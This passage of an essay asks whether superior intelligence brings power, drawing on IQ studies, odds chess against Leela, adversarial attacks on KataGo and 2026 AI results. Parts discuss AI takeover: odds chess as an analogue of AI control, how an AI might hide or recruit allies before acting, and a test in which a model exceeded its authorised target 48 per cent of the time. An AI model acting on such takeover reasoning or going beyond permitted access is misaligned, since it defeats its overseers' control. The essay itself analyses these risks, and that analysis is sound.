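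Grace made a more cautious version of the objection in 2022. She accepts that intelligence helps people gain power, but notes that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy do too. She knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually outweigh disadvantages in all of these. Someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 per cent of people, apparently earns only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, has little influence on world events. Grace also notices that many people who became rich and famous through their intelligence did so by displaying it, as comedians and novelists do. Engineers, who use their intelligence to make decisions about the world, become famous less often. She allows that this may only reflect which fields give a few stars enormous rewards.

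### Gifted children forty years on

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in the United States in 1971. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, it covers more than 5,000 people in five groups. Four groups took the SAT, a test for students about to leave high school, when they were around 12 or 13. Very bright children tend to get nearly everything right on tests meant for their own age, so only a harder test can tell them apart. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) followed 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01 per cent.

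In *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014), David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,037 men and 613 women who had been in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning at 13. About forty years later, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 per cent were top executives at Fortune 500 or similarly well-known companies, and 2.4 per cent were lawyers at major firms or organisations. Together they held 681 patents and had won $358 million in grants.

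These rates are far higher than in the general population, but they add up to only about 145 of the 1,650 gifted children, so more than nine in ten reached none of the three positions. Even a Fortune 500 executive has far less power than someone would need to take over the world.

The children took the test before they had careers, so success can't have raised their scores. But the figures don't separate ability from prosperous parents, good schools or the encouragement that came from being picked out at 13.

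### Who runs Swedish companies

Sweden provides a less selective sample, because for decades the army tested almost every man at about 18. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer's *Are CEOs born leaders?* matched the army's records to the later careers of 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some time between 2004 and 2010. The records include a cognitive test, a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and emotional stability, and height.

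The median chief executive of a large company, one with at least $1.3 billion in assets, had scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive test, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. He ranked above 92 per cent on the psychologist's rating and was taller than 74 per cent. Doctors, lawyers and engineers were on average slightly cleverer than these chief executives.

About 17 per cent of these chief executives came from the top 4 per cent in cognitive ability, so a man in that top group was roughly four times as likely as the average man to run a large company. Intelligence can therefore improve a person's chances a good deal even when most of the top jobs go to people who are only fairly clever.

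Yudkowsky could object that the cognitive test is too narrow, since skill at steering events also includes handling people. Adams and colleagues' combined measure of all three traits partly answers this objection, although it also counts height. The median head of a large company scored higher than 95 per cent of men on that measure, but more than 60,000 men scored higher than he did, and about 18,000 of them worked in management. These managers outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than a hundred to one, so it is hard to believe that nearly all of them didn't want the top job. Adams and colleagues suggest that experience, connections and luck do much to determine who gets it.

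The three traits also account for little of what chief executives earn. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as other men, and still earned 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the traits.

### Politicians and their brothers

Political office is closer to what Chollet had in mind. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used the same army tests to study Swedish politicians. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, and members of parliament 0.84, which correspond to IQs of about 110 and 113. Losing candidates scored lower than winners, and ordinary councillors scored lower than mayors. Swedish politics therefore selects for intelligence, but only moderately. Academic political scientists scored higher than politicians on the cognitive test but had some of the lowest leadership ratings.

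Dal Bó and colleagues could also partly separate ability from family background. The gap in scores between elected politicians and their brothers was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population. If only rich or well-connected parents mattered, the brothers would have scored about the same as the politicians. The earnings of the politicians' fathers were also spread almost evenly across the national range, whereas the fathers of doctors and chief executives were richer than average.

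The comparison controls for what brothers share, such as their parents' money and name. It doesn't show that intelligence itself won the elections, because the cleverer brother may also have been healthier or more ambitious. Sweden is also an old and stable democracy with inexpensive campaigns, so family may count for much more elsewhere.

### Whether ability stops paying at the top

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) found in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* that, among 59,000 Swedish men, average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. Bol told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and social environment probably play a large part in the highest salaries.

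The plateau doesn't appear in Finland or Norway. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, examined similar records for 336,000 Finnish men and found that average ability rose faster towards the top of the earnings distribution. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings had an average cognitive score at the 68th percentile, and the top 1 per cent of earners averaged the 80th. Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later found almost the same pattern in Norway, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Terviö could not explain why Sweden differed.

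All these figures describe how clever high earners are, but the argument about power depends on how much more a cleverer person gets. If luck decides who gets the very highest salaries, the people who earn them will be only moderately clever on average, even if extra ability raises everyone's expected pay. Terviö found that Finnish earnings rise with ability across the whole range, and slightly faster near the top. Even in Sweden, Adams and colleagues found that each step up in cognitive score went with roughly the same percentage increase in a chief executive's pay, up to the top 1 per cent of scores.

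Terviö cites a study in which about 7 per cent of Finnish men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, a review of research on gifted people, reports no threshold beyond which more aptitude stops mattering.

The objection is right that clever people don't rule, but the evidence doesn't support the further claim that being cleverer soon stops helping. Greater intelligence keeps helping by a moderate amount within the range these tests can measure. However, pay and patents are imperfect measures of power, and nobody has comparable data on how much control people have over events.

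### John von Neumann

The mathematician John von Neumann was as clever as anyone of his time, and he worked close to people in power. Born in Budapest in 1903, he gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical foundation and helped found game theory. In 1945 he wrote an influential description of how to build a computer that stores its own program, drawing on the work of engineers who got too little credit.

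At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by using explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. The idea wasn't his, but in 1943 he argued that carefully shaped charges could make the squeeze much faster and more even, which helped persuade the laboratory to prioritise implosion. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project still took a great deal of work after he arrived. She thinks a few individuals may have halved the labour it took, but that they were more likely to be the people running it than the scientists.

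After the war von Neumann had more influence on weapons policy than almost any other scientist. In 1953 he advised the US Air Force that hydrogen warheads would soon be light enough for a missile to carry between continents. In February 1954 a committee he chaired called for a much faster missile programme, and the next year President Eisenhower made the programme a top national priority. By then von Neumann was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme.

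He did not get his way on other questions. In 1945 he sat on the committee that put Kyoto at the top of its list of targets for the atomic bomb, but the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, removed it. Around 1950 he reportedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal, but neither Truman nor Eisenhower did so. In 1954 he testified in support of Oppenheimer, whose loyalty was under investigation, but the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

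Von Neumann tended to succeed when powerful people already wanted something close to what he proposed. The official who set up the missile committee strongly supported missiles before von Neumann reported. Szilard's petition, which the government didn't want to hear, had no effect. Von Neumann's intelligence made him valuable to powerful people, and they gave him some of their power on terms they could change. But he spent most of his life on mathematics and never ran for office, so his career can't show how much power he would have gained if he had wanted to rule.

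### Cars of the same model

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered the claim that geniuses don't solve seemingly unsolvable problems with three names: von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky begins his reply to Chollet with this answer, but his main argument is that even these people were too similar to everyone else to show what a very different mind could do.

He argues this from genetics. Children get a random mixture of their parents' genes. Suppose some new mental ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population has each one. The share of people who have all ten is

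$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

A combination of many uncommon genes occurs too rarely for natural selection to favour it strongly. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone already has most of the parts, so Einstein can't have had a large new piece of mental equipment that other people lacked. Nor was his brain a hundred times larger than theirs or ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same model, with the same engine in slightly different sizes.

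The argument is sound, but a shared design doesn't guarantee similar performance. Like Vinding, Grace uses chess ratings as evidence that human ability varies widely. If the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, as she estimates, the worst could expect the equivalent of one win in 100,000 games against the best. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, so the human range was wide enough that researchers needed about forty years to cross it. Much of that range comes from practice, though, and a beginner and a grandmaster may have been born with similar ability. Chess ratings therefore don't show that raw intelligence varies as widely as skill does.

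Yudkowsky next turns to his usual example of chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, and someone who treated it as the limit of what minds can do would have concluded that no human could walk on the Moon. This refutes any argument that treats the best member of a species as the limit for all minds. He makes the same point with AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program.

The chimpanzee example is less effective against Grace, who is sceptical mainly about machines somewhat cleverer than people. A chimpanzee slightly cleverer than any other would not have built a rocket, and no human built one alone. Some 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, using centuries of accumulated science. The example shows that a large enough difference in intelligence can matter enormously, at least when many of the more intelligent minds work together over generations.

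Finally, Yudkowsky says that von Neumann's career is weak evidence about minds much greater than his. We can easily imagine a world in which a brain a hundred times larger and a million times faster could do almost anything, yet von Neumann achieved only what he did. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that power keeps rising steeply with intelligence beyond the human range and that it levels off. If geniuses would fail to rule 90 per cent of the time in the first case and always in the second, then seeing them fail lowers the probability of the first case from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent.

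I think this argument succeeds against Chollet's inference from the fact that geniuses don't rule. But if we can learn little about much larger differences in intelligence from the differences between people, von Neumann's achievements are also weak evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that a greater mind would gain control.

### How much cleverer is enough

IQ can't be used to measure how large a gap would be needed, because it shows how rare a score is among people, not an amount of ability. An IQ of 190 is six standard deviations above the average, which about one person in a billion would reach. That score doesn't mean the person has nearly twice the ability of someone who scores 100.

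Grace gives two rough reference points. AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, whereas systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. Few people would dispute either, but they are so far apart that they leave it largely open how capable AI systems would need to be to take over.

Extra intelligence could also run into limits. In one post, Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, further work makes hardly any difference. The blogger Alex Towell criticises the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Grace calls the room for improvement "headroom" and thinks it varies by task. No machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, forks are already about as good as they can be, and chaos may make weather impossible to forecast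 beyond a certain point. But she guesses that many tasks have a lot of headroom, especially those that people do by clumsy mental methods or where the time spent thinking limits how fast the task gets done.

In competition for power, unlike in making forks, a small advantage over a rival can decide the result, as it can in chess. But the advantage disappears if the rival improves as well. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as they do now.

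Yudkowsky doesn't assume that results rise in proportion to thinking. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast as they do now, their field might advance only fifty times as fast. But that guess is about research, where the main obstacle is the difficulty of the problem, while people who want power also face opponents.

Grace describes that situation with two imaginary rivals, Charlotte and David. One theory is that whoever has more control now will tend to gain an even larger share later. Another is that the more intelligent rival will gain, even if the other starts with more money and allies. If Charlotte is cleverer but David is richer, the theories predict different winners, and we can't tell from either how much cleverer Charlotte would have to be to overtake him.

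## Games in which the stronger player starts with less

Chess offers a way to measure how much cleverer Charlotte would have to be than David. When two players of very different strength want an even game, the stronger one can give odds, which means starting without a pawn, a knight, a rook or even the queen. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries masters gave odds to persuade amateurs to bet against them, and today computer programs give odds to people. Because players have ratings, one can estimate how many rating points make up for each missing piece.

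### What a missing piece costs

A player with a lead of 400 rating points should be ten times as likely to win as the opponent, according to *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who has helped to develop several chess programs, has spent years fitting handicaps to this scale. When koedem (2019), in *Human odds games*, asked for a conversion, Kaufman suggested one for games in which each side has 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. The game is about even if the stronger player's lead is

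$$\text{lead} = h \left(\frac{\bar R}{2000}\right)^2$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the two ratings and $h$ is 100 for a pawn, 500 for a knight and 700 for a rook. A knight is then worth 125 points when the players average 1000, and 1,125 points when they average 3000.

An extra knight helps beginners little because they often lose pieces by accident. Kaufman estimates that it is worth about 50 rating points to the average eight-year-old. Good players keep the extra piece and know how to win with it, so a better starting position helps them more.

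In 2024 Kaufman published more detailed estimates for games of 10 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. The table shows the rating lead a player needs for an even game when starting without each piece.

| Missing | Against a 1600 player | Against an 1800 player | Against a 2000 player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 77 | 95 | 117 |
| Knight | 349 | 442 | 570 |
| Rook | 488 | 635 | 846 |
| Two knights | 884 | 1,248 | 2,000 |
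| Queen | 1,733 | out of reach | out of reach |

He assumed that perfect play would rate about 4000, higher than the 3600 that Vinding cites. By these figures, even a program that played perfectly could not start without its queen against an 1800-rated player and expect to score half the points.

### An amateur against Stockfish

*When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes an experiment in which an amateur with an estimated rating of 1100 played Stockfish 14, rated about 3549. On equal terms, the amateur's chance of winning a game would be about one in 1.3 million. But when Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. When it started without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without one rook, it won about twenty games in a row before the amateur drew, and the amateur needed about thirty more games to win one.

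The amateur beat the queenless Stockfish by exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The amateur started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 per cent. Once all the knights and bishops were gone, the lead had grown to 50 per cent, at 27 points against 18, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

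The post uses this result to dispute a comparison by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compared a war between humanity and a superintelligence to an amateur's game against a grandmaster, in which the details don't matter because the amateur will lose. The post answers that the amateur wins with an extra queen, and that people who caught a rogue AI early might have a much bigger advantage. It adds that a less intelligent AI under human control might be enough to defeat a cleverer one.

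Many readers replied that Stockfish was the wrong program to test because its developers had built it for games with equal forces, and later results have largely proved these readers right.

### Leela without a knight, a rook or a queen

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program based on a neural network. A small group that includes Kaufman has adapted it to play at a handicap, and anyone can play these versions online.

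At first, strong humans usually won such games. Komodo Dragon, another leading program, played three matches against grandmasters without one of its knights, winning three games, drawing eight and losing ten. In March 2024 the Czech grandmaster David Navara beat an early handicap version of Leela by 7–3. The developers then trained a network for these games. Marcogio9 (2024) reported in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that this network won an unofficial knight-odds match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 15–3. In December 2024 Leela won a knight-odds match against Awonder Liang, an American grandmaster rated about 2670, with six wins, seven draws and one loss.

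| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each human player | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, 2024 | 3–5 minutes plus 1–3 seconds a move | 3–7 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, 2024 | mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
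| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, 2025 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Queen, while the human gives up a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

The last row comes from a public challenge that Kaufman describes in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). He offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed before Xiong, whose international blitz rating was over 2700, won the prize. Even Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day. Defeating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, although a player facing such a deficit would normally resign at the start.

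The Jerusalem event gave people far more time to think than blitz does. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that Leela without a rook played at a rating of 2321 there, compared with 2909 in blitz games with top grandmasters. Kaufman concludes that slow play gives the human side about 600 points. That estimate may be too high, because Leela tends to perform better against stronger opponents and the blitz opponents were much stronger. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela performed at 2417.

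Kaufman now thinks that in slow games Leela would score evenly when starting without a rook against an international master rated about 2400, or without a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. But winning with an extra rook still takes accurate play. Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 per cent. A poster in the forum discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* explains that a player with an extra queen can lose a piece and still be well ahead, but a player with only an extra rook who loses a piece has just a small lead over a far stronger opponent.

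Results from open online play are less reliable than these matches. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that they overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder challenge, while those who lose keep trying. People also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual.

### Playing for mistakes

An ordinary chess program judges a move by the best reply to it. If $V(m,r)$ is the program's chance of winning after its move $m$ and the reply $r$, it looks for the move with the highest value of

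$$V_{\text{perfect}}(m) = \min_r V(m,r)$$

Against a person, it would do better to weight each reply by the probability $p$ that the person will choose it:

$$V_{\text{human}}(m) = \sum_r p(r \mid m)\, V(m,r)$$

Suppose a program is badly behind and has two possible moves, both of which lose against perfect replies. If it plays a quiet move against a person, it wins 5 per cent of the time. The other move sets a trap that only one reply escapes. A person finds that reply 60 per cent of the time, so the program wins the other 40 per cent.

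Kaufman applied the same reasoning to a real position in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). Someone asked why a move that allowed a forced checkmate was better than one that gave up a rook. He replied that even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate, but any grandmaster would win with the extra rook.

Stockfish can't take advantage of this difference. One reader of the amateur's post complained that in lost endgames Stockfish's king runs away to delay checkmate as long as possible, which leaves its other pieces without help and makes it easier for the opponent to win. Another reader compared Stockfish to an AI that never sends a dangerous design to a laboratory because it assumes the staff are also superintelligent and would see what the design was for.

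Leela's handicap network learned from games against a program that imitates strong human players. The network avoids exchanges, even when this puts it at some disadvantage, and keeps the position complicated. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler observed in 2024 that in odds games the best moves matter much less than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often has to give up even more pawns to create chances.

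A comment on the Leela data adds that until recently, letting the program search further ahead could make it play worse. The search looked for strong replies, so after about a thousand simulated lines of play it would find the answers to the program's best traps, and the program would then avoid moves that would have worked against people.

Another method, used by the developer of KataGo, a leading program for the board game Go, is to have the program play both sides of some training games while letting one side examine up to eight times as many lines of play. The stronger side learns to prefer positions in which the weaker side is likely to make mistakes, and the weaker side learns to keep the position simple. Since the same network plays both sides, it soon learns to counter any trick that works too well, which encourages general methods over memorised ones.

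This makes a large difference at queen odds. An amateur rated 1100 could beat Stockfish, but a person now needs a rating of about 2400, close to international master strength, to break even with Leela in blitz. Some of the gap comes from the time limits, and some from practice, since the amateur could plan for the handicap and Stockfish had never trained for it. Still, the gap shows that a test can badly underestimate what an able system could do from a poor start if the system hasn't been trained for it.

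### What the odds games suggest about AI risk

People worried about AI can fairly take Leela as evidence against the common intuition that material advantages always outweigh differences in skill. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends playing against Leela for this reason. The post also describes odds chess as a tiny analogue of AI control, the attempt to get useful work from possibly disloyal AI systems by restricting and monitoring them. But it says chess probably won't settle the debate about control, because the main concerns it raises there are about whether people can tell good research from research that merely looks good.

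Leela's network also learned from a large number of practice games, which it could lose without consequence, an advantage that a disloyal AI might lack. In a passage that the post quotes, supporters of AI control point out that a team testing its safeguards can learn from a failure and try again, whereas an AI that is caught may not get another chance. The AI may also know less about the safeguards than the testers do. On this view, a system with Leela's ability but no practice at the particular handicap might perform more like Stockfish, at least at first. A much more general mind might need less practice, but we can't learn how much less from chess programs.

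### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with less knowledge than earlier versions of AlphaGo. Those versions, including the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, and after three days of playing itself, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

MIRI argues that machines may spend little time at the human level, noting that within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

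The program lacked human knowledge, but it played 4.9 million games in those three days. A person playing five games a day would need almost 2,700 years to play as many. Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by experience as well as by prior knowledge, so by that definition the program's learning is much less impressive than it seems from the time alone.

In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky rejects a sharp distinction between Go and the rest of human knowledge. He says civilisation also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since no aliens taught us. That is a good reason to think a mind can build up knowledge without a teacher. But people had to play these "games" with real crops, ships and furnaces. Like Wills at Cooper Creek, they couldn't run millions of simulations.

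### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join the other side. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had a day for each move, and his opponents chose theirs by vote. Four young players, including the 15-year-old American Irina Krush, recommended moves, and people analysed the game together on a public forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

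Kasparov's win supports Yudkowsky's view that people combine their abilities badly. But Kasparov said that he had put more effort into this game than into any other, and the World kept the game about even for much of it. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly if they had played alone. They played far above their usual level by discussing the position and often following Krush's analysis.

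The World also had handicaps that a better organisation could have avoided. It had to discuss its plans where Kasparov could read them, and a vote could override its best analysts. The game therefore shows that coordination can make up for much of a gap in skill. Both sides could also use chess programs, so the game wasn't purely a contest between human minds.

### How to beat KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo plays much better than any human. According to a commenter on the amateur's chess post, it can let the best players in the world start with three or four extra stones and still have an even game.

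In 2022 the AI researcher Tony Wang and his colleagues trained another program solely to defeat KataGo. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it lost to amateurs. Its main method was to let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a large ring, and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

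KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 members of the same team tested that defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, usually with variations on the ring.

For critics of the argument from humanity's rise, KataGo shows that a superhuman record doesn't prove superhuman play everywhere. Its weakness against the ring is a clear example of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence, a gap that no human of similar strength would have. Wang's program didn't need to outplay KataGo in general to beat it.

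The case is weaker evidence that people could defeat a hostile AI than it may seem. The researchers found the weakness by training a program against a copy of KataGo that stayed fixed during the attack. People might be able to do the same with another AI system if they had copies of it, but they would have to do so before the real contest. A system that could study its own defeats might also fix such a weakness, although the failed defences show that this can be hard even when the weakness is known.

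### How far a board resembles the world

Chess players learn the result within hours and, as Lee pointed out, see the whole board. People seeking power often have to act on incomplete or false information. One commenter on the amateur's post argues that poor information can make even a large advantage in intelligence matter little in a single contest. A much cleverer person can't forecast the weather a year ahead better than a meteorologist, and controlling the weather might take fewer resources than measuring the atmosphere precisely enough to predict it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly concludes from chess programs that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

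Other differences favour the stronger mind. In chess, a fast program still has to wait for its opponent's move, but in the world it could act a thousand times while people were deciding what to do. It could also bargain, recruit allies or hide until its position improved. One commenter finds it implausible that an AI would start a war from the equivalent of queen odds, since even a person in its place would know to wait. The amateur agrees that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would help the more intelligent side, but replies that people might discover the AI before it was ready and fire a missile at its server farm, which would be difficult to stop by intelligence alone.

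The lack of fixed rules helps both sides. During the Second World War, Germany forged British banknotes in Operation Bernhard. One commenter thinks a more ruthless version could have wrecked the British economy, and that an AI could exploit many equally weak institutions. Another answers that the government could have issued new notes and used tax and bank records to undo the damage. Unlike a chess player, a government can often change the rules after falling into a trap, if it notices in time.

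Games give some support to MIRI's claim that more options favour the stronger mind. Skill can't force a win at noughts and crosses, which offers few choices, but it matters a great deal in chess. One commenter thinks the world is so much larger than chess that people navigate it like a four-year-old playing their third game of chess and forgetting half the rules. That may be true, but a large world also contains many narrow situations in which almost nothing can be done.

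### Positions that skill cannot save

In chess, a player with only a king loses to a player with a king and a rook who knows the standard method, as most club players do. Even against the best defence, the method
 can force checkmate within 16 moves. Computers have worked out the result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and even the strongest player can't save a lost one unless the opponent makes a mistake.

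Starting a chess game without a queen is almost certainly a loss against perfect play too. Leela can win from there because people don't play perfectly and a full board leaves them many ways to go wrong. The outcome therefore depends on both how far behind the stronger player is and how hard it is for the other side to use its lead.

A near-beginner described losing several games to Leela when it started without only its queen. The same person beat Leela on about the ninth attempt when it started with its queen but without its bishops and knights. The player gave up some material to exchange pieces, until Leela had so few possible moves that the player could check each one for danger.

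## AI systems of 2025 and 2026

Leela plays only chess and KataGo plays only Go. The leading AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose models, trained on an enormous range of material and used for almost any work people do on a computer. They allow a more direct test of whether a machine can work across domains, find routes to a goal that people missed and succeed from a poor start.

### Mathematics, proteins, ciphers and a humanoid

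Yudkowsky's 2007 essay lists several feats that sound absurd when promised together, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started in a simpler area of mathematics, then steered Claude towards one where it might be possible to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

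The proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to get through it, while the computer needed much less. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library said they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

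General-purpose models also did well in other fields that autumn:

- **Proteins.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes new proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News, which was summarising a report in *Nature*.
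- **Ciphers.** An engineer used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, as AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026). The keeper of an online list of unsolved ciphers said that people using AI had cracked most of it in about a month.
- **Robots.** In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

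The robot results are good evidence of crossing domains because OpenAI did not advertise GPT-6 Astra for controlling robots. It promoted Astra mainly for using computers and showed off the 3D models it made of houses and car parts. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee then connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. By the fifth attempt, it had painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge.

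OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which descends from the grid puzzles that Chollet designed so that developers could not get a high score through practice. By Yudkowsky's definition, these systems are far more like Kasparov, who could pursue goals in many domains, than like Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

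This does not settle the matter, because Chollet's formula divides by experience, and these models have had more of it than any person could get in a lifetime. People also chose the problems, supplied the laboratories and, in Alpöge's case, steered the work.

The models' abilities are uneven as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. This is roughly what Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect of strange intelligence.

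### Flaws in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms and gives no methods. The companies told the US government first. They say the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect newer US standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

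Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The US National Security Agency had already urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the switch. Bloomingbit, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

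Five days earlier, Anthropic had published a separate attack on some of the mathematics related to the newer standards. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack doesn't break the standards, but expects it to improve. The US standards agency, NIST, says it remains confident in them.

These discoveries support the claim that a list of known routes may leave out the one that matters. Specialists look for flaws in widely used algorithms, and they had missed these. But the discoveries are more like a chess combination that a player overlooks than like the air conditioner of 1517, because British experts could see that the result was valid once someone showed it to them.

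Cryptographers had also expected that someone would eventually break the older methods, and governments had adopted replacements before they knew exactly how it would happen. Defenders can sometimes prepare for an attack without predicting its route, but this works only if people learn of the weakness before an attacker has made much use of it. The companies reported the weakness in this case, whereas Yudkowsky worries about a system that would find one and not report it.

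It would also have to be willing to go beyond what it was authorised to access. OpenAI tests this by giving a model a difficult or impossible task and checking whether it goes beyond its permitted target. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement in a few months, but OpenAI designed the test itself.

### A shopkeeper called Claudius

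Since 2025 several organisations have given AI agents a little money and told them to run a business. An agent is a model that can use tools such as email and a web browser and work through many steps without waiting for a person. These trials are the best evidence of how AI systems do when they start with few resources.

The first well-known trial was Project Vend, which Anthropic ran in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran a small shop. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products and not to let its balance fall below zero. Claudius chose the goods, set the prices, wrote to suppliers and talked to customers on the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs did the physical work.

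Claudius did some of this well. The Decoder reports that it found Dutch specialities for customers and set up a service for advance orders. But it lost money, partly because Anthropic's staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes for what The Decoder calls a fraction of their cost. At one point it became confused about whether it was a person.

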